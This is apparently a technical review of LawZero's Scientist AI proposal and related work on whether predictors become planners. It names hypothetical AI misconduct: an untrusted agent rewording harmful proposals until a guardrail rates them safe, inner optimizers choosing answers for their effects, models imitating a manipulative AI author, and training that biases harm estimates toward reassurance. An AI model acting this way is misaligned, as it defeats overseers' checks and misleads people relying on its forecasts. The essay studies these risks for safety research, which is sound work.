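The Predictor needs an outer program, which LawZero calls the scaffold, to do anything beyond answering questions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts what those actions would do. The scaffold may call an untrusted AI agent, but the scaffold's own criteria for choosing must be explicit and open to audit. For example, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that when several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold has to choose among them.

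The scaffold also runs a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harm that the designers specified, both with and without the release. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause the harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

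The formal rule compares log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which makes it stricter about increases in small risks than in large ones. An answer that raises a harm's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds about eleven times as much risk.

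Small increases can also accumulate. 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.09 would all stay under a threshold of 0.1, but if the increases added up, they could raise the harm's probability from 0.1% to 89%. The researchers therefore need a separate assumption that the guardrail would keep total risk acceptable even if the Predictor gave the exact posterior.

### The safety bound

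The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get past it. The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has screened them, would raise the log-odds of the harm, measured under the exact posterior, by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

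The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It says that at every training step $t$,

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a million. If training makes them a billion times more common, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

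The overall probability of danger is the average of the shares in the separate bands, weighted by how often training lands in each. No share can exceed $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average can't either. The same bound holds for a system trained by reward, although its $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be huge. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

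The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 of the chatbot's messages to each user. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$.

The researchers also give a geometric version. Think of a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for the harm. On average, a share $m/d$ of the direction's squared length lies in those dimensions. The chance that the share reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

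$$\exp\Big[-\frac{d}{2}\, D\big(v \,\|\, m/d\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes/no variables with those probabilities of "yes". With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1%. The chance of reaching even 2% is below about $10^{-849}$.

Real networks may not behave this way, because they use the same internal features to answer many questions. A single false belief, such as that gradual persuasion is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If 1% of the predictors in a band held that belief, about 1% of them would be dangerous. The researchers' theorem doesn't assume independence, and they accept that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. They therefore require training to include enough safety questions, so that such a belief should noticeably raise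 the loss.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that no training signal points toward dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if danger correlated with something that affects training, such as gradient size. The researchers propose comparing predictors with equal loss to see whether such features predict proxies for danger.

Researchers cannot compute either factor directly in practice. They could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them proves little. Random untrained networks are also unlikely to help much, because almost all of them have high loss, while the finished Predictor should have low loss.

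### What the safety case depends on

Consequence invariance alone can't keep inference free of goals. Language model pretraining also uses a fixed body of text and doesn't reward the model for the effects of its output, yet LawZero considers it one of the two sources of implicit agency. If LawZero is right, the Scientist AI's advantage over a language model at that stage must come mainly from how it labels data and what it learns to predict. The approach would therefore depend heavily on contextualization, for which there is no working method yet.

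The formal results cover only part of the argument:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if training can't increase the dangerous share without limit |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small | Argued informally |
| The guardrail is adequate when the Predictor gives the exact posterior | Assumed |
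| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it will receive | Assumed, given enough data and computation |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with proposed tests |

For readers who doubt the claims about the two factors, the researchers offer a simpler result, that the finished system is safe if the Predictor eventually matches the posterior and the guardrail is adequate. This result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces before that point, and every Predictor anyone actually has will be imperfect.

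None of this depends on recognizing an algorithm in the weights, because the theorem treats a Predictor as a function from questions to probabilities. Belief propagation is only one way to compute such a function, and its presence in the network wouldn't satisfy any of the theorem's requirements. Two networks could even have identical weights when only one came from consequence-invariant training, if engineers had chosen the other for its effects after release.

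The case is also mostly untested. LawZero proposes experiments to check its assumptions, some of them fairly simple, such as rewording a question to see whether the answer changes. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, an October 2026 paper about existing language models, uses another relevant measure, the divergence between a model's probabilities and the correct posterior. The Scientist AI is still in development. Canada and Germany agreed in September 2026 to fund the work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

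### Whether accurate prediction requires goals

A long-standing objection is that a sufficiently good predictor will turn out to be an agent. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a consequentialist, a system that makes choices based on their consequences, can handle many more situations than a collection of rules of thumb. The model that best fits the data is therefore likely to be a consequentialist. One commenter replied that people build predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by trapping an existing agent and asking it for forecasts.

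The reply explains why training can start without an agent, but not why it couldn't produce one. Forecasting people who plan may require some planning. If someone wants to reach the airport, for example, working out a good route may be the easiest way to predict where they will turn. Such planning is harmless if it serves only to answer the question, but the danger is that the network might also use it to choose answers for their effects.

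LawZero's researchers don't rule out an inner optimizer, a part of the network that searches for outputs that serve its own objective. They argue that a dangerous one would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or have to produce coordinated errors, which the bound already covers. That is correct, but it makes the size of $R_{\text{shell}}$ even more important, because if accurate predictors often contained inner optimizers, dangerous predictors might not be rare in the low-loss bands.

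### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another objection concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a system to report what it believes about questions whose answers nobody can check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee success.

One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. The labels are always right during training, but some code outside the training set has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system would report any of these faults it detected, while one that had learned to predict the engineer's verdict would call the code correct. Both perform perfectly in training, so a method that selects only for capability could produce either.

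Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI, but they define honesty by a system's single best guess, whereas the Predictor reports probabilities. Proper scoring rules can reward honest probabilities, but no such rule exists for the single most likely value. This difference helps when someone can check the answer, but it doesn't determine how a system will answer questions that nobody can check.

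A better defense is that LawZero's training isn't supposed to be indifferent. Its objective must have only one minimum, the posterior on every permitted question, including questions about things nobody observes. A Predictor that simulated the engineer would then have a higher loss wherever the engineer's likely verdict differed from the posterior. The theorem's condition fails if LawZero can build such an objective, but this is difficult because the data contain only observations.

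Exact inference can do this when the model fixes the meaning of its hidden variables, as it did for the pump's unseen condition. In the Scientist AI, these variables get their meaning from natural language. The phrase "this code is correct" could come to mean "a good engineer would call this code correct", a meaning that would fit most of the training data almost as well.

LawZero's researchers reply to the original ELK problem but not to this theorem. They expect the model to learn the intended meaning because the meaning it learns has to explain measurements, paraphrases and contradictory claims together, and a distorted one would do so less efficiently. This is plausible where the data contain independent checks, such as whether a program crashes, but less so where human opinion is almost the only evidence. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the research program might be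 hard, he named drift in the meaning of hidden variables and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

He doesn't claim to solve ELK. He argues that with enough data and computation, people could trust the Predictor's confident answers, even though it might fail to reveal something it knows. That would be enough for a cautious guardrail, which could block any action the Predictor wasn't confident was safe.

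The formal version of this claim is weaker. Unjustified confidence becomes rare across the questions the system receives, but it may not disappear. An untrusted agent could search for the exceptions by rewording a harmful proposal until the Predictor rated it safe. Bengio says that the agents will also need a design that prevents such attacks, and the safety theorem doesn't cover them.

The proof also doesn't cover every use of the Predictor. LawZero's researchers say that a complete system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. Someone could write a program that queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a chosen result, carries out that action, and repeats the process. The Predictor's answers could all be honest and still provide all the foresight the program needs.

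## Whether the question asked turns an inference engine into a planner

A program that uses an honest predictor to pursue a goal can word its questions in different ways, and the wording affects the answers. If the predictor's model covers actions and their outcomes, there are three basic queries:

- $p(\text{success} \mid a)$ is the probability of success, given that somebody took action $a$.
- $p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ is the probability of success if somebody sets the action to $a$ from outside, regardless of what usually leads people to take it. This is an interventional query.
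- $p(a \mid \text{success})$ is the probability that somebody took action $a$, given that they succeeded.

The walker's 72% chance of going right first came from the last of the three queries. Planning as inference is best known for that query, but its answer is often the worst of the three for a planner to act on.

### Habit and hidden luck

Suppose action A reaches a goal with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.3, but people choose A only 10% of the time, perhaps because they learned B first. Out of 1,000 people, 100 choose A and 90 of them succeed, while 900 choose B and 270 of them succeed. Therefore

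$$p(B \mid \text{success}) = \frac{270}{270 + 90} = 0.75$$

This correctly describes the people who succeeded, but anyone who acts on it will choose the worse action. Conditioning on success triples the odds of A, from 1:9 to 1:3, but B is still more probable because people habitually choose it. That remains true unless people already choose A at least a quarter of the time. The walker didn't have this problem because it picked its directions at random.

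Following the answer still helps a little. Someone who picks A 25% of the time succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 36% for people who follow their habits. If everyone followed the answer and engineers trained a new model on the results, the odds of A would triple again, and the new model would recommend A 50% of the time. Repeating the process would raise this to 75% in the third round and 90% in the fourth. Toussaint and Storkey got the same improvement from expectation maximization, but here a population takes the place of the algorithm.

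Hidden causes create a different problem. Suppose the fish are running on half of all days. A fishing trip succeeds with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.2 on the others. Crews often hear which kind of day it is, and they pack beer for a celebration on 90% of the good days and 10% of the bad ones. If A is packing beer, which has no effect on the catch, then

$$p(\text{success} \mid A) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

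$$p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(A)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

In the first line, the beer is evidence that the crew heard good news. In the second, someone packs the beer regardless of the news, so the chance of a good day stays at 50%. A crew that planned with the first query would find that trips with beer succeed 74% of the time and trips without it 26%, and would wrongly conclude that bringing beer helps them catch fish.

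| Query | Habit example | Fishing example |
|---|---|---|
| $p(\text{success} \mid A)$ | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| $p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(A))$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $p(A \mid \text{success})$ | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The first two queries agree in the habit example because nothing hidden affects both the choice and the result. When a hidden factor affects both, the model can't answer the interventional query without knowing what causes what, as *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) stresses. If packing beer attracted the fish, the records of beer and catches would be identical, but 0.74 would be the right answer to both queries.

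### Sequence models that take the desired result as input

Researchers have trained networks to answer the outcome-conditioned query. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict the next action in a record, given the past states and actions and the total reward still to come, called the return-to-go. This is much like training a language model to predict the next word. To use the transformer, someone enters a high return and carries out the actions it predicts. On Atari games and other standard tasks, it matched or beat the leading methods of the time for learning from recorded data without a model of the environment. *RvS* (2021) then brought return-conditioned and goal-conditioned methods into one framework.

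This training teaches the network to predict what happened in both good and bad episodes, without rewarding it for high returns. The user sets the goal by entering a target score. Ideally, the same weights would reproduce a beginner's play for a low score and an expert's for a high one. Someone who studied only the weights could accurately describe them as a sequence predictor.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network converges to with unlimited data:

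$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the behavior in the records and $g$ is the requested return. The calculation is the same as in the habit example. The network's policy weights each habitual action by a forecast of what the action leads to, so it is a form of planning, though weakened by habit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with several returns at once, so that a user can set a target for each.

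Habit can cancel the advantage of a better action. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the better action gives a return of 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, but the recorded behavior chooses it with probability only $\epsilon$. The other action gives a return of 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and is chosen with probability $1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a network asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time, while always choosing the better action would succeed 90% of the time. Asking for a different return doesn't help, because the only other possible return is 0.

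They also proved a guarantee. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest chance that any step has an unusual result, $\alpha$ the smallest share of recorded episodes that reach the requested return from any starting state, and $H$ the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the user lowers the request as rewards come in, the policy's average return falls short of the requested one by at most

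$$\epsilon \Big( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \Big) H^2$$

With ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.4 if half the recorded episodes reached the requested return. If only 1% did, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. When every action has only one possible result, the policy is optimal if the user requests the best achievable return and some recorded episodes reached it.

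That condition can be very hard to meet. In another example, one route can earn twice as much as another, but only through choices that appear a tenth of the time in the recorded behavior. An episode must contain a long run of these rare choices before its total exceeds anything the worse route could earn. With 20 steps, the records would need on the order of ten billion episodes. A standard planner, which works out values one step at a time, needs only enough examples of each step.

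For the same reason, return-conditioned networks have trouble with trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes. One traveler might take a fast route to the station but miss the train, while another takes a slow route and catches it. The best trip combines the fast route with the train, but neither traveler took that trip. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that conditioning on returns can't generally combine episodes this way, even with unlimited data. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "the central limitation" of the approach and covers variants designed to overcome it. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) is another attempt to fix the method.

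Luck is also a problem, because of the same over-optimism that made marginal inference take a bad gamble. Nuijten and colleagues still list this over-optimism as a known challenge for planning as inference. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed it in trained sequence models. In the paper's gambling game, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A network asked for a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

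Paster and colleagues proved that a network of this kind reliably achieves a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Winning a gamble does not meet this condition. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded episodes so that the groups carry no information about luck, then conditions on each group's average return. In the gambling game, each group could contain the episodes that share an action, so asking for an average of 1 would select the safe action.

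On a scale where 1 is the best possible average return, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling game, 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. Each score comes from only three training runs, but the differences are large. They also support the mathematics, because ESPER does better by replacing a lucky return with the expected return, which ordinary planners maximize.

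### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A network that acts on its own predictions can go wrong even when no return is requested. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, and a network learns from records that show the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew. The expert finds the prize in whichever box they open, so $p(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$ for both boxes. When the network chooses without the expert's knowledge, the correct probability is $p(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = 1/2$. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will open a box at random and predict a prize with certainty.

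This kind of error can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose a network trained on the fishing crews' behavior runs a boat for several days, when the fishing is either good every day or bad every day, and happens to pack beer on the first day. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it will assign a 90% probability to good fishing. After a failed trip, it will still assign 69%, although the correct figure is 20%. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot with the same fault, which keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has told it that the menu is tacos.

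They argue that conditioning on a goal generally fails for the same reason. The user chooses the goal, but conditioning on it uses it as evidence about hidden facts. In the fishing model, entering "success" raises the probability of a good day from 50% to 80% before anyone has left the harbor.

The problem disappears if the network has access to the hidden fact the expert was using. Otherwise, the network can fix it by treating its own actions as interventions and their results as ordinary observations. Ortega and colleagues say that a network imitating an expert this way will converge on the expert's policy under broad conditions.

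A network that conditions on a goal and mistakes its own choices for evidence may perform badly, but it still selects actions because they are associated with the goal. Poor results are therefore weak evidence that a network isn't planning.

### Asking for a good document

Outcome conditioning can also happen without any mention of actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyzes language models as predictors of what a data collection process would pick up, much as one might predict what a camera will show. A prompt then works like an observation, from which the model infers what kind of world would contain that text and predicts how the text continues. Later evidence can change what the model infers about the past, as with the pump's second noisy reading.

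Asking a model for an exceptionally good document therefore also affects who it infers wrote the document. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the likely players would have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Similarly, a model asked for a complete solution to AI safety might infer that an AI wrote it, possibly to manipulate its readers.

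Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability that a highly capable AI wrote a given document, and that such an AI would have a 50% chance of producing work of the quality the user asks for. If the user asks for competent work, which humans produce 10% of the time, the probability that an AI wrote the document is about 0.5%. If the user asks for work so good that humans produce it once in 100,000 attempts, the probability rises to 98%. The most probable answer is then whatever the AI would have written for its own purposes, even though the user asked only for quality.

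The model doesn't need to share those purposes or be as capable as the author it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person who tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do. That person's advice would be dangerous even though they have only human abilities. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version, in which a prompt leads a language model to imitate a type of person and act out goals the prompt never mentioned.

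The user can try to make an AI author less likely, for example by specifying a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model assigns a one in 1,000 chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and can fake any evidence, conditioning on observations less probable than that is likely to produce the superintelligence's work. They conclude that conditioning is safe only for results that humans could plausibly achieve without AI. Decision Transformers could help because they let the user request a specific level of reward, but they also make it easy to request far more reward than any recorded episode achieved.

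The argument depends on the model being a predictor of the world, which is only one of several possibilities that Hubinger and colleagues list. They are less sure that this description fits models trained further on human feedback. Their experiments are only suggestive. An early GPT-3.5 model ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but they note that its training may have biased it toward saying so.

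A system that only gives probabilities can still be asked this kind of question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a good enough Predictor could in principle do everything a language model does. Someone could ask for the probability of each possible next word in a text, pick a word, and repeat. If the text is a successful plan, the chosen words will spell it out.

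### Planning with interventional questions alone

Interventional queries avoid errors due to habit and hidden causes, so allowing only those might seem safer. When the Scientist AI's Predictor answers such queries about its released predictions, the $\mathrm{do}()$ is allowed to change only its estimates about the future, not those about the past. Ortega and colleagues recommend the same remedy for a network that wrongly treats its own actions as evidence.

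But interventional queries are also the best ones for a planner. In the habit example, a program could ask for $p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(A))$ and $p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(B))$, get 0.9 and 0.3, and choose A. It would succeed 90% of the time, twice as often as a program that followed the outcome-conditioned answer. Each question only asks for a forecast, and neither expresses a preference for success. The planning is in the comparison:

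$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; p(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$$

The same method works for sequences of actions. For the walker's three moves, eight questions are enough to find the best sequence. Twenty moves give more than a million sequences, but a program can look a few steps ahead at a time or drop unpromising sequences early. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude one sequence model, the Trajectory Transformer, from their analysis because it chooses actions by planning with its learned model.

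Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a predictive model in this way, to search many possible arguments and actions for those that would best persuade people to slow down AI development. They consider this risky and would limit it to forecasts of a few days to a week. They also warn that a program that picks the action predicted to make the most people happy could choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. An interventional query correctly estimates an action's effects, but it doesn't ensure that the measured outcome is the one people wanted.

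Selecting answers only for their accuracy doesn't always avoid a choice between outcomes either. Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast $q$ to remain correct after its own effects, where $x$ is the context, $y$ the event and $\widetilde Q$ the released prediction:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Suppose that forecasting a 5% chance of a bank failing would reassure its depositors and make 5% correct, while forecasting 90% would start a run on the bank and make 90% correct. Both forecasts meet the requirement, so the scaffold's choice between them also determines how likely the bank is to fail.

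### What a restriction on questions would have to cover

A rule against asking which action goes with a desired outcome would be too strict in some cases and too weak in others. It would stop a doctor from asking which drug a recovered patient took, even though the doctor may only want to reconstruct the past. It would miss the program's comparison of 0.9 with 0.3 and the user's request for an excellent document, because neither involved that question.

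A rule that allowed outcome-conditioned questions only about past events would permit the doctor's question. But a Decision Transformer learns entirely from past events, and users apply its answers to decisions they haven't made yet.

Banning comparisons between actions also fails. A program could generate actions at random, query the inference engine about each one separately, and carry out the first with at least an 80% chance of success. In the habit example, it would reject B and accept A without comparing them.

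Limiting the number of questions doesn't help much, because a single question can contain the comparison. "A is more likely than B to succeed" is an ordinary statement that is either true or false. A program could get a 20-move plan by asking about 20 such statements, each saying that a given move in the most promising sequence is to the right. Asking 20 questions instead of a million can therefore move the planning from the program into the inference engine, which now has to work out which sequence is most promising.

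A restriction that covers all these cases has to apply to the whole exchange. Let $r$ be the predictor's forecasts of what each available action would lead to, including any it makes internally. Let $D(r)$ be the action that results from the questions, the answers and any rule for choosing among them. The exchange is free of planning only if

$$D(r) = D(r') \quad \text{for all possible forecasts } r \text{ and } r'$$

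In other words, changing the forecasts must never change the action. If we swap 0.9 and 0.3 in the habit example, the comparison selects B instead of A, so it fails the test. The program with the 80% threshold fails in the same way. So does a Decision Transformer, because its policy depends on forecasts of the return from each action.

This condition excludes even the Scientist AI's own guardrail, which blocks actions when the predicted harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to rank possible outputs on safety grounds. A weaker condition could allow a system to use forecasts to block actions but not to select them. However, if the designers counted any action with less than an 80% chance of success as harmful, the guardrail would block everything except A and so choose the plan. The weaker condition therefore works only if failing to reach the goal doesn't count as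 harm.

A predictor that only prints the forecasts for every action meets even the strict condition, because the exchange doesn't produce an action. A person or a few lines of code could then pick the action with the highest number.

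## Whether a goal can sit inside the model that inference runs on

A predictor that only reports forecasts and leaves the choice to someone else can still influence that choice if its forecasts are biased toward one outcome. Correct inference can produce this bias when the model it runs on includes a preference, because the preference then affects the forecasts along with the evidence.

### One factor, two readings

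Suppose a company asks a network whether a new cleaning product will harm anyone, and the evidence supports a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4. Suppose the model also contains a factor that multiplies the odds of harm by 1/4, because people preferred reassuring answers during training. The odds become 1:16, and the network reports a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

Every message in this calculation is still correct, and 6% is the exact posterior for a model that includes the extra factor, so an investigator who checked each step against a textbook would find no mistake.

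The same factor could also have an innocent source. Suppose a laboratory tested the product and found nothing wrong, and that result is four times as likely for a harmless product as for a harmful one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of harm by 1/4, and 6% is the right answer.

This ambiguity is completely general. Let $p(y)$ be a prior and $g(y)$ any positive factor with a largest value $M$. The posterior is proportional to $p(y)\,g(y)$, and we can read $g$ as either

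$$p(e = \text{yes} \mid y) = \frac{g(y)}{M} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big) = g(y)$$

On the left, $g$ is the likelihood of some evidence $e$. On the right, it is an exponentiated reward $r$ with temperature $\beta$. Both readings give the same posterior because $M$ cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Reading an optimality variable as evidence has a long history in statistics. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, in which the modeler adds an auxiliary variable that depends only on $y$ and specifies its likelihood. The optimality variable has the same form, although nobody has observed anything. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) notes that researchers have no widely accepted way to interpret such soft evidence, even when no rewards are involved.

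Economists have used the same ambiguity to model wishful thinking. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, writes a person's beliefs as

$$\pi_f(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{\psi f(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ is what the person would believe with nothing at stake, $f(s)$ is how good state $s$ would be for them, and $\psi$ is their degree of optimism. He points out that this is Bayes' rule with $\psi f(s)$ in place of the log-likelihood. The same belief can therefore come from many mixtures of information and desire:

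| Odds of harm from evidence alone | Factor from preference | Reported odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 1/4 | 1:16 |
| 1:8 | 1/2 | 1:16 |
| 1:16 | 1 | 1:16 |
| 1:32 | 2 | 1:16 |

The last row is a pessimist who has better news than the optimist in the first row and reports the same 6%.

### Reward maximization that ends in a posterior

Training can put such a factor into a network without anyone specifying it. Developers of language models often collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to earn high reward. If reward were the only aim, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured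 human preferences perfectly.

Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with weight $\beta$, so training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

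The denominator doesn't sum to one, so let $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is a prior multiplied by a factor. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is mathematically the standard justification for variational inference.

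Suppose the original model answers "harmful" 20% of the time and "safe" 80% of the time when asked about the cleaning product. Raters give "safe" a reward of 1 and "harmful" a reward of 0, regardless of the evidence.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Factor in favor of "safe" | "Harmful" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.4% |
| 0.72 | 4.0 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.001% |

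The third row is the reassuring factor from the first example, and here ordinary reward maximization produced it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the penalty weight as controlling how strongly the model updates. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while under a weak one the model updates almost as if the supposed observation were absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, where the original model is the prior and the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal under the reward. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame, because maximizing reward without a divergence penalty ruins the model, while methods that minimize a divergence work well even when they are not reinforcement learning. This is a good argument about why the method works, but it does little to settle whether the resulting network has a preference, since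 the "evidence" is still an assumption that somebody chose to make.

In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes what the original model would have written, given that the text turned out inoffensive. This is conditioning in the strict sense, and the factor is a real probability. But the model conditions on the text being inoffensive before the text exists, so the calculation is also a way of getting inoffensive text.

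Korbak and colleagues separate modeling from inference in this process. Modeling defines the distribution the developers want, and inference approximates it. Either can fail without the other. Identifying an inference algorithm in a network therefore leaves open whether there is also a preference, which would belong to modeling. The inference could even take place outside the weights. A program that draws answers from the original model and discards unacceptable ones samples from a posterior of the same kind without further training.

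Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. Hubinger and colleagues report that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account doesn't explain the observation that expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. The exact factor of four is therefore an idealization, but the direction of the change is not in doubt.

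People's beliefs may work similarly. In lecture slides on belief choice, Leahy (2017) models an agent who chooses what to believe by weighing the pleasure of a belief against a penalty for distorting the truth. *Wishful Thinking* bases this penalty on the KL divergence from what an objective observer would believe. Solving the problem in the slides gives a prior multiplied by an exponentiated utility, which is the same formula as $\pi^*$ with a belief in place of a policy.

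### Posterior samplers trained as reinforcement learners

Conversely, a network trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm may have learned only a posterior. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are the clearest example. A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time and is trained to produce each finished object $x$ with probability proportional to a given positive score $R(x)$. If $x$ is a hypothesis and $R(x)$ is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data, the network learns to sample hypotheses from the posterior.

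Suppose a GFlowNet diagnoses a pump by adding faults to a list. The data leave two equally probable diagnoses: a worn seal alone, or a worn seal and a cracked pipe. The network can reach the single fault by one route and the double fault by two, since either fault can be added first. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, given $\log R(x)$ as its reward, would make all three routes equally likely, so it would return the double fault two thirds of the time instead of half.

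Earlier researchers had concluded from this problem that GFlowNets and reinforcement learning coincide only when every object has a single route. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved otherwise. They fix a backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$, which gives the probability that a partial object $s'$ came from $s$, and use it to define a reward for every step:

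$$r(s, s') = \log P_B(s \mid s') \quad \text{while building}, \qquad r(x) = \log R(x) \quad \text{at the end}$$

With this reward and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy is the GFlowNet's policy. In the pump example, the two routes to the double fault each get an extra $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, which halves their weight. The three routes then have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so each diagnosis comes up half the time.

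The value function here assigns each partial object the logarithm of the total weight of the routes through it. When "worn seal" is on the list and the network has not yet decided whether to stop, the value is therefore $\log 1.5$. For any policy $\pi$, the value at the start is $\log Z$ minus the divergence between the distribution of routes $\pi$ takes and the posterior over routes, so maximizing value is the same task as matching the posterior.

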